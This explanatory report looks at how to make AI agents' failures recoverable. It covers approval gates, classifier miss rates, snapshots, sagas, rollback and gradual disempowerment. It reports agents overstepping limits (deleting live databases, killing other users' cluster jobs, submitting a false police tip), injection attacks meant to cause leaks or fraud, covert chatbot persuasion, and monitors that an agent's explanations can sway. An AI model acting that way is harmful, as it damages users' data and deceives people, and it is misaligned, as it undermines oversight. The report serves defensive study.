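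With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 11% in the August study, which is within that range, so the two results don't conflict. The August commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier to catch. The 52 actions are the better guide to an agent's own mistakes because they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

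A third set of figures comes from deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% shouldn't be read as the miss rate in real use.

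Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

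These figures support the same conclusion as the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they can't show how often agents cause harm in general. They also depend on grades assigned by a model. Because the severity scale ran from fully reversible local changes to irreversible harm across a company, the results can't show whether auto mode mainly prevented irreversible harm or large harm.

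In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the earlier test, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily asked it to overwrite the project's history. As with the customer returns that *POLAR* blocked, knowing whether the action was reversible wasn't enough, because a harmful deletion and a useful one can differ only in what the user wanted.

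The information a reviewer sees affects these judgements. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow a bad action. When Anthropic also included the explanations and the tools' output, the classifier got worse at spotting overeager actions. This gives reason to doubt AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning. People may need some explanation to understand a request, but a plausible one could also persuade them to approve a mistake. It is safer to show reviewers facts about an action's consequences. The classifier now checks whether a project has unsaved work before a command that might discard it, and whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

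The classifier uses some extra computing and sometimes blocks harmless calls. A block rarely ends the task, because the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. Among business customers, people who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't, though this may be because the most active users adopted it first.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. Difficult cases then go to the kind of reviewer who did badly in the study, although someone called in after repeated blocks has more reason to read carefully than someone answering a long series of routine prompts. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which will add protection only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

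### Relying on the agent's own caution

An agent can also hold back from irreversible actions by itself. This adds very little overhead and applies to every action, including those that no gate checks. But it relies on the same model whose mistakes the other safeguards are meant to catch.

Developers try to build in this caution through written principles. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec told models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse, ideally without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, a model might save a backup, do a trial run or record how to undo its changes. In one example, a user asks the model to get rid of old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead of deleting them.

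OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the section on side effects had moved from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

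OpenAI's Model Spec still has a root-level rule that models must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The new version also says they must not delegate work to get around a restriction. These rules don't guarantee compliance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

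Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as making its choices clear and reversible. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules of action, but the two documents call for much the same behaviour on irreversible actions.

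Without a gate, models differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, the agent read content with instructions meant to make it do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or committing fraud.

| | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | Attacks that succeeded, automated review |
|---|---|---|
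| Recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Automated review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost none would have succeeded against Claude even without review, so the test provides little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works. The comparison between companies also needs some care because the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its review system shortly before Anthropic published the results.

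An agent that ignores every malicious instruction can still delete too much when someone asks it to tidy up. The 52 overeager actions came from an agent that was trying to help its user.

### Choosing which actions need approval

AWS sorts agent actions into three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions go ahead, but the operator is notified. A person must approve high-risk or irreversible actions. Singapore's IMDA similarly asks for human approval at important checkpoints, including before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

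The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) puts more weight on consequences. It has human supervisors step in at "consequential events", meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, safety or similar impact. Reversibility matters mainly in choosing where to start, since the playbook recommends that companies first use agents where errors are minor and reversible.

If irreversibility alone decided which actions need approval, the customer-service agent would need approval for every reply. Someone who has approved 50 routine replies is less likely to notice that the next one has a confidential file attached. Requiring approval for trivial irreversible actions can therefore make approval of serious ones less effective. This is another reason to leave ordinary replies to an automatic check and ask a person to review only messages with attachments, large refunds and other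 actions that could cause a large loss.

The notification tier works best for actions that someone can still reverse. Once an email has been sent, a notification can only help the operator limit the damage or stop the next email.

### Detection before the act

A gate that relies on a person or a classifier is itself a form of detection, even though the reversibility rule contrasts prevention with monitoring. The person or classifier must judge whether each action is a failure, and is sometimes wrong. Checking before the action runs eliminates the detection lag, which is essential for an irreversible leak, but it doesn't eliminate misses. If a classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts four harmful actions has about a 53% chance of getting at least one through.

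Missing a bad action also matters more when the action is irreversible. If monitoring overlooks an overwritten record, someone may still find it later and restore the old version. But if a gate lets a file leak, finding the leak later doesn't undo it. Calling a gate "prevention" can therefore give a company too much confidence in it.

This removes much of the conflict between the rule and the Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, which calls for real-time detection of irreversible actions. The report counts financial transactions, deletions and messages as irreversible. The Partnership on AI defines real-time detection as automated monitoring that can halt the agent or call in a person, and it recommends checks before, during and between actions. The checks before actions are gates, so the two approaches agree on this point.

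Sources differ over how much to rely on structural barriers. The Partnership on AI recommends several layers of detection because no single control will catch everything. It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitoring system may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Withholding a permission avoids both problems, but it also prevents the agent from doing useful work that requires that permission.

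Srikumar objects that constraints miss failures nobody predicted. This is a good argument against relying on a list of forbidden actions, but a weaker one against withholding a broad ability. An agent that can't reach anything outside the company can't leak a file to outsiders, even by a route nobody thought of. The objection is strongest when the agent needs the dangerous ability for its job. The customer-service agent has to send email, and nobody can list every harmful email in advance, so something has to check each message before it goes out.

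When an agent does need a dangerous ability, the company can often limit how much harm one mistake could do. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An agent may need to stop its own jobs, but it rarely needs permission to stop other people's. If the cluster had allowed Claude to stop only its own jobs, the others would have survived even if the classifier had missed the commands.

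## Making more failures recoverable

Engineers can change whether a failure is recoverable. In the earlier cost example, staff found only half of the overwritten customer records before the backup expired, and the cheapest protection was approval plus monitoring, at $7.56 per action. If the company kept old versions long enough for staff to find 99% of the errors in time, monitoring alone would cost $1.25 per action, and adding approval would no longer be worthwhile. Longer storage is therefore worth buying if it adds less than about $6.31 per action.

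Before a company classifies a failure as irreversible, it should ask what it would take to make the failure recoverable. The main techniques are saving the earlier state, logging every change, delaying the final effect, and preparing a compensating action for each step.

### Saving the earlier state

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Taking one just before each risky action preserves more recent work than a nightly backup does, but it uses more storage and slows the agent down.

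Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an early version of this approach for language-model agents in *GoEX*. They argued that people can often judge an action's result more easily than the code that performs it, so a person should be able to let the agent act and then review the outcome. This is safe only if the person can undo a bad outcome or something limits the damage.

GoEX, software for running agents' actions, can undo a database change in two ways. The first uses a transaction, a group of changes that the database treats as a single unit. GoEX leaves the transaction open until the user accepts the result. Until then, the database guarantees that it can cancel all the changes, but other users may have to wait. The second way makes the change final at once and has a language model write a command to reverse it. This avoids the wait, but the command may be wrong, so GoEX first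 tests it on a small imitation of the database, which the model also writes. The imitation may lack the feature that would make the reversal fail on the real database.

For web services, GoEX looks up the reverse action in a table. If the table has no entry, the model proposes a reverse action, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action. Such an error is tolerable for a chat message but not for a company's only database. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

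When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits what the agent can access. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's password or key, so a request to send a Slack message does not give the agent access to a bank account. *GoEX* is a design paper and reports no tests of how often its methods work. Its definition of undo is also broad enough to include deleting a sent Slack message, even though the recipient may have already read it.

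*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) prevents the agent from altering the snapshots. The language model runs in one process and can only propose actions. A separate process checks each proposal and carries out those it allows. Before overwriting or deleting a file or changing a configuration, this second process saves a complete copy of it.

By default, Parallax keeps at most 100 snapshots, each for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest snapshot whenever it reaches 100, an agent that overwrites 200 files in an hour will lose its first snapshots in about half an hour. A hijacked agent might also delete an important file and then make 100 trivial edits to push out its snapshot, without ever touching the snapshots directly. A limit based on age alone would prevent this but could fill the disk.

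Fokou tested Parallax by feeding 280 harmful actions directly into the checking process, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The default settings blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because Fokou found gaps in the rules during testing and closed them before the final results.

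The figures also measure only blocking, and Fokou gives none for restoring. Three attacks got through under the default settings: one deleted a temporary file, one sent data out in a web request, and one listed a program's settings, which can include passwords. A snapshot could help with the first at most. Fokou acknowledges that snapshots cannot reverse emails or calls to outside services, and the call that deleted PocketOS's database went to an outside service.

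### Keeping a record of every change

An append-only log records each change in order, and nobody can alter earlier entries. To recover, staff restore an old snapshot and replay the log, skipping the bad changes. Suppose the agent overwrites a customer's address at 9:05 and an employee adds a delivery note at 9:10. Restoring a snapshot from 9:04 would fix the address but erase the note. Staff can then replay every later entry except the agent's to recover the note, as long as nothing later depended on the wrong address.

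A log also records what the agent has done, so that undoing its steps doesn't depend on the agent's memory, which may be wrong. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) asked several models to plan lifts to a wedding and then told them about a traffic accident at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver setting off for the airport at about 1:00, although he had already reached it at 12:40 under the original plan.

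Some widely used agent software now includes these tools. According to *MatOS* (2026), LangGraph saves checkpoints from which an agent can resume, and DeepSeek's agent software uses an append-only log for recovery and replay. But restoring the agent's session does not restore a customer database that the agent changed, so the database needs its own history.

Besides taking up storage, permanent logs complicate requests to erase personal data. If a customer makes such a request, the company has to remove the data from the log too, and may then be unable to replay the entries that used it.

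### Delaying the final effect

A company can also replace an irreversible action with a reversible one that has nearly the same immediate effect. STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs cloud services, turns a request to delete a file into a move to a backup volume. The file disappears from its original location, but someone can still restore it. Railway's 48-hour window for restoring deleted volumes works similarly.

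Keeping a recoverable copy does not suit every purpose. Moving a file to another volume on the same disk frees no space, so an agent whose task is to free space may look for a command that deletes the file permanently. If a customer has asked for erasure, the company must eventually delete the hidden copy as well. The delay before permanent deletion has to be long enough for someone to notice a mistake, but short enough that the deletion still serves its purpose.

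Patil and colleagues suggest that services also offer dry runs, which show what an action would do without doing it. A dry run of a bulk email could list 4,000 recipients when the user expected 40.

### Compensating in reverse order

Databases can hold a transaction open for a second but not for the days it may take to arrange a trip, because other customers need the same seats and rooms. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed an alternative in *Sagas*. A saga divides a long task into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which becomes final at once, and pairs each step with a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If step 4 fails, the system runs

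T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

so that the task either finishes or ends with compensation for every completed step.

Chang and Geng apply this to a trip from San Francisco to Germany. The agents book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. If the cancellation fees are $20, $50 and $200, the traveller ends up with no trip and $270 less, so the cancellations compensate for the bookings without restoring the traveller's original position. Finding another hotel in Cologne would usually be better.

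The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose the customer-service agent charges a card and then tells the warehouse to ship the goods. If it has to back out, it should stop the shipment before refunding the card, because if it issued the refund and then failed to stop the shipment, it would have given the goods away. For the same reason, the one step that nobody can undo, such as an email confirming the order, should come after every step that might fail.

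Compensating actions can fail too. If each of three cancellations works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only about 86% of the time. A saga also doesn't hide the unfinished task from other people. While the agent holds the last room in Berlin, another traveller may book a worse hotel, and cancelling the room later doesn't undo that booking.

The tests of SagaLLM show little about how well compensation works. Chang and Geng compared it with four language models on four planning problems, two about a family dinner and two about the wedding. They describe individual results but give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic accident correctly, but GPT-o1 also produced a schedule that got everyone to the wedding in time. None of the problems required cancelling a real booking. The examples support the claim that agents need an outside record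 of their progress more than they support the claim that compensation repairs the damage.

*POLAR* tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions on the same simulated customer-service tasks as its own gate. The adaptation raised the average task score in seven of 18 combinations of model and business area, but cut it by about half for the two strongest models on retail tasks. *POLAR* cautions that these results don't settle how well the original would do. The task scores, like those for *POLAR*'s own gate, do not measure prevented harm.

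### An agent whose job is to undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, offer the best experimental evidence that undo helps. One agent in STRATUS detects failures in a cloud service, another diagnoses them, a third tries repairs, and a fourth undoes repairs that make things worse. To judge this, STRATUS calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

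The weights are positive, and the severity score is infinite if the whole service is down. With every weight set to 1, ten alerts, three broken commitments and two unhealthy machines give a score of 15.

Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the state, runs the commands and recalculates the severity. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15. Another repair raises severity from 12 to 18 partway through but lowers it to 9 by the end, so STRATUS keeps the repair.

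Chen and colleagues prove that severity between repairs never exceeds its starting level, because an accepted repair cannot raise it and a rejected one is undone. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS enforces the first assumption with a lock. To help meet the second, it refuses actions that have no undo, but Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult when a change involves an application's own data or outside systems.

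Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers severity only before and after each repair, so customers still experience the period when severity is at 30. The score also doesn't count lost data. A repair that cleared an alert by discarding the records that caused it could lower the score, so the company would depend on STRATUS's rules against destructive commands to prevent such a repair.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates failures in cloud services. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. All three versions used GPT-4o.

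| Version | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try another without undoing the first | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying alone solved one more problem than a single attempt, and undoing the failed repair before retrying solved six more than retrying alone. Failed repairs evidently left the service in a state where the next repair rarely worked. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap is large.

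The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems, compared with 9% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight of them it took advantage of simulated faults that vanished when it restarted the affected part of the service. Chen and colleagues warn that this might not work in reality, where a wrong setting or a broken machine is still there after a restart.

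### How rare rollback is

Few research systems for long-running agents have any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback.

Those 27 include three kinds of rollback. Some restore the agent's own memory, some compensate for a half-finished task, and some undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues describe the last kind as "rarer still", although it matters most to the people an agent affects.

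Rolling back an AI's action requires preparation when the action is taken. Suppose a customer-service agent has stored an outdated refund policy and follows it for a month. Correcting the stored policy takes a minute, but the company can find the refunds that relied on it only if it recorded the policy behind each refund at the time.

The survey counts research works, so it cannot show how many commercial products offer rollback. Ding and colleagues call their collection a scoped map rather than a census. Benchmarks may add to the neglect of rollback. AppWorld and τ-bench, two that they discuss, test whether an agent acted correctly but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action, so developers don't improve their scores by building an undo function.

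### What survived in three losses

Three reported losses, two of them familiar from earlier, show which copies were still usable afterwards.

| | What disappeared | What happened to the copies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replit, July 2025** | Jason Lemkin's live database | The platform's rollback still worked | Lemkin restored the data himself |
| **PocketOS, April 2026** | The live database and the backups stored with it | Only the host's off-site copies were recent enough to help | The host recovered the data, apparently in full, more than 30 hours after the deletion |
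| ***The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026** | The finished edit of a television season | The backup failed | The season needs a full re-edit, and its premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027 |

The third loss may not have involved an AI agent. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) describes a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, which cited unnamed sources who said that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server and that the agent wiped the edits. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). TV4 has a reputation to protect, but a named broadcaster's account is still better evidence than that of anonymous sources, and human error is not a flattering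 explanation. The case is therefore included here as evidence about backups rather than agents.

The PocketOS incident shows most clearly why a backup within the agent's reach may not make a failure recoverable. The only recent copies that survived were those that neither the agent nor the customer could delete. A backup within reach is still useful against smaller mistakes. If an agent can edit customer records but has no permission to delete storage, last night's copy will survive anything it does to those records. The company should work out the worst the agent could do with every password and key it might find, and count only the copies that would survive.

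Even a backup kept out of reach can fail. *The Challenge Sverige* had a backup, but it failed when the producers needed it. A company should therefore count only backups it has tested.

A full re-edit also suggests that the raw footage survived, in which case the season is recoverable in a sense. People can edit it again, but the work takes weeks and the season misses its premiere. Crane's customers did something similar when they rebuilt bookings from emails and calendars. Keeping the source material somewhere separate is a cheap second defence, but someone should estimate how long rebuilding would take before relying on it.

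### Resilience in society

Societies also have to choose between preventing failures and recovering from them. In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1988) contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them. He favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger and know an effective remedy, and argued that a society should otherwise rely more on resilience.

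One of his reasons is that most predicted dangers never arrive, and money spent on preventing them is unavailable for those that do, whereas general resources such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity can be used against almost any danger. Another reason is that people discover many dangers, and many ways of making things safer, only through trial and error. A society that permits no trial until someone has proved it harmless does not gain that knowledge.

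Backups fit this argument well because the company has to decide in advance which data to save, but not predict how it will lose them. The same copy helps after an agent's mistake, a fire or a burglary. This partly answers Srikumar's objection that constraints work only against failures someone predicted. However, withholding an agent's permission to delete the database is a clear case for anticipation by Wildavsky's own test, since the danger is well known and the remedy is easy to apply.

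Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply a similar idea to AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks. Resilience could mean that a hospital can work on paper for a week, or that a bank can reverse a wave of fraudulent payments, without either having to know in advance which AI system will cause the trouble.

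The pace of AI's effects matters a great deal here, because organisations need time to learn from one failure before the next. If they adopt AI slowly, a hospital that suffers a bad failure can warn others before they have the same one. But a second failure may happen before anyone has understood the first if AI's effects arrive much faster than organisations can adapt.

Resilience also requires that enough people and institutions survive the failure. A hospital can restore its patient records, but it can't bring back a patient who died while the records were unavailable. After a long blackout, a country can rebuild only if it still has enough engineers and working courts and banks. Recovery also often depends on outside help. Railway's staff could work on PocketOS's data because few other customers needed the same help that weekend. If a fault in a popular model had deleted a thousand databases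 in one afternoon, most of their owners would have waited much longer. Trial and error is not an acceptable way to learn about failures that could kill very large numbers of people or destroy the institutions that organise recovery.

Broad limits, such as keeping AI agents off the control systems of a power grid, can help even against a catastrophe nobody foresees. A defender of Wildavsky could reply that anticipation does no better than resilience against such a catastrophe, but that applies mainly to precautions aimed at one particular danger. Broad limits give up more benefits as AI becomes more useful, so the case for them is strongest where the possible loss is largest.

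### When undo encourages risk

A good undo function may also lead people to take more risks. Suppose undo reduces the average cost of a failure by 80%, and a company responds by letting its agent take six times as many risky actions. The company's total losses then rise by 20%. This may still be worthwhile, because the agent also does much more work. With undo, STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of its AIOpsLab problems and at least five times on more than 30%, and it solved far more of them as a result.

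The trade-off is worse when the additional work includes actions that can't be undone. The company in the earlier example has agents that make 100,000 calls a day, 800 of them irreversible. If it lets the agents do five times as much of everything because it has better backups, they will make 4,000 irreversible calls a day, none of which the backups can reverse. People may also review less carefully once they believe they can reverse whatever they approve. Patil and colleagues present undo as a way to let agents work with little human supervision, so they intend for people to check less in advance.

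The company can avoid much of this by giving the agent more freedom only over actions the company has made recoverable. For example, better database backups justify letting the agent edit more records without approval, but not letting it send more email.

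## Recoverable failures that are found too late

A backup is useful only if someone discovers the failure before the backup expires. A failure therefore stays recoverable only while

detection lag + repair time < undo window

Suppose a software update makes the customer-service agent swap two digits in some of the phone numbers it saves. Each day it does this to another 200 customers' numbers. The company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days, so staff could restore any number within a month of the error. But nobody notices until day 45, when 9,000 numbers are wrong. The oldest backup left is from day 15 and already contains the first 3,000 errors. Staff can restore the other 6,000 numbers, but they will have to find a way other than phone to ask the remaining 3,000 customers for theirs.

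| Discovered on | Wrong numbers | Numbers staff can restore | Numbers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Day 30 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Day 45 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Day 90 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |

A company that classified this failure in advance would have called it small and fully recoverable. That description is correct for each number on the day the agent changes it, and for all the numbers until day 30. After that, each day of delay makes another 200 errors permanent.

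The table's figures also hold only if repairs take no time. If an employee needs three minutes to check and restore each number, 6,000 numbers take 300 hours. Working eight hours a day, the employee fixes 160 numbers daily while another 200 lose their last good backup. An employee who works every day and starts with the oldest errors could save 4,800 of the 6,000 numbers, compared with only about 2,700 when starting with the newest. The company can avoid losing numbers during the repairs if it stops deleting old backups as soon as someone finds the problem. Keeping them takes only a little extra storage.

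Regular audits can shorten the detection lag. Suppose the agent saves 20,000 numbers a day, 1% of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 100 at random every two weeks. The first audit has about a 63% chance of catching at least one wrong number, and the first two together have about an 87% chance. But the second audit falls on day 28, which leaves two days for repairs before the first errors become permanent.

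The reviewer also has to recognise the error, and a phone number with two swapped digits looks normal. If the reviewer spots only one wrong number in five, the chance of discovery by day 28 falls to 33%. Doubling the sample would raise it to about 55%. Letting the reviewer check the number against the customer's original message would bring the chance back to nearly 87%.

### How much can go wrong before a correction

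*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when developers can rely on correcting an AI system after it makes mistakes. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much by itself, and developers need to care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Christiano compares the system with an aligned one, meaning one that does what people want. The goal is to keep the total difference between them, over T decisions, to at most about

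ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that any one decision could lose, assuming good decisions afterwards, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it is retrained on the results of a given decision. The system can therefore do up to ρ × k in damage before a correction.

If one decision can lose at most $10 and k is 100, the system can lose $1,000 before developers correct it. Leaving aside a constant factor in the formula, the limit on total losses over a million decisions is $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over four million decisions it is $2 million, or 50 cents per decision, because the system keeps learning. But if problems take ten times as long to find, k is 1,000 and the limit for a million decisions rises to $10 million. The guarantee is then worthless, because a system can't lose more than that even if it loses the full $10 on every decision.

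Christiano reaches this limit by splitting the total loss into the losses from single decisions and applying a result about learning from a stream of examples. Mathematicians have proved that result for convex problems, in which a series of small improvements leads to the best answer. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano has no proof for that case, but he expects a similar limit to hold.

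The argument also requires someone who can tell a good decision from a bad one. Anyone with the right phone number can recognise a wrong one, but Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. He also imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Even there, he writes, the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people can't understand, so they could examine every step and still miss the harm.

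Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes. AI control researchers, who study how to safely use AI systems that may be working against their operators, also separate single decisive failures from many small ones that leave time for correction.

### When every step is reversible

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a long series of small changes could cost people their influence over society. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even repressive governments have needed people to staff their security forces, which limited what those governments could do. If AI systems take over most of this work, that protection weakens, and so do deliberate controls such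 as voting and consumer choice.

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence to AI "effectively irreversible", though no single step towards it has to be. A company that replaces its accountants with AI can hire accountants again next month. Ten years later, switching back is much harder, because students have stopped training for a job they expected to disappear, and competitors that kept the AI have lower costs. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits may also have less reason to listen to people who want to slow the change down. Each step makes earlier ones harder to undo, but someone who reviews one decision at a time will see only reversible decisions.

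This argument about incentives is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how difficult new laws are for people to understand. But they leave open where the tipping points are. Until someone knows that, nobody can say how long the failure will stay reversible or whether society is likely to notice in time.

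*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If the disruption slowed that progress, for example by setting off a political backlash, people would have more time to respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a different ending in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. People would notice that event, but by then they would have lost much of their ability to recover.

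### An experiment on slow persuasion

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could gradually change what people believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one form of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

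| Effect, compared with participants who had not experienced it | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
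| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The 1-point change could easily be zero. The effect on the full set of three questions was statistically significant, but only just.

Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in how far participants' views had moved, though growth would be expected if small nudges added up. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings to persuade them had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

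These results are evidence against accumulation, but few participants received enough persuasion for much to accumulate. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. On average, participants had 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if their chatbot argued for it, and 1.8 if it argued against it. The experiment is good evidence that a cautious chatbot rarely finds an opening, but it can't show what a hundred mentions over several years would do. A company could also train a model to be persuasive, whereas Velez and colleagues only gave theirs instructions.

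Opinions can also drift back without repair. In a separate test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Three weeks later, the effect on their views had shrunk to about 60% of its original size.

Even with persuasion this restrained, participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could audit a chatbot's answers, because covert persuasion has to appear in what it writes. They also note that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close race. But the effects of persuasion on an election can be undone only until voting day, so an audit that finds the cause a month later will not change the result.

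In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than the experiment, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to find. Neither source tests the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which nobody has to deceive anyone because companies and governments openly choose AI for being cheaper or working better.

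### Failures that nobody was looking for

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police had known nothing about it until then.

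The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. It therefore did little harm, but Anthropic's monitoring played no part in that. If detectives had received the tip in July and followed it up, a retraction in October would not have recovered the time they spent.

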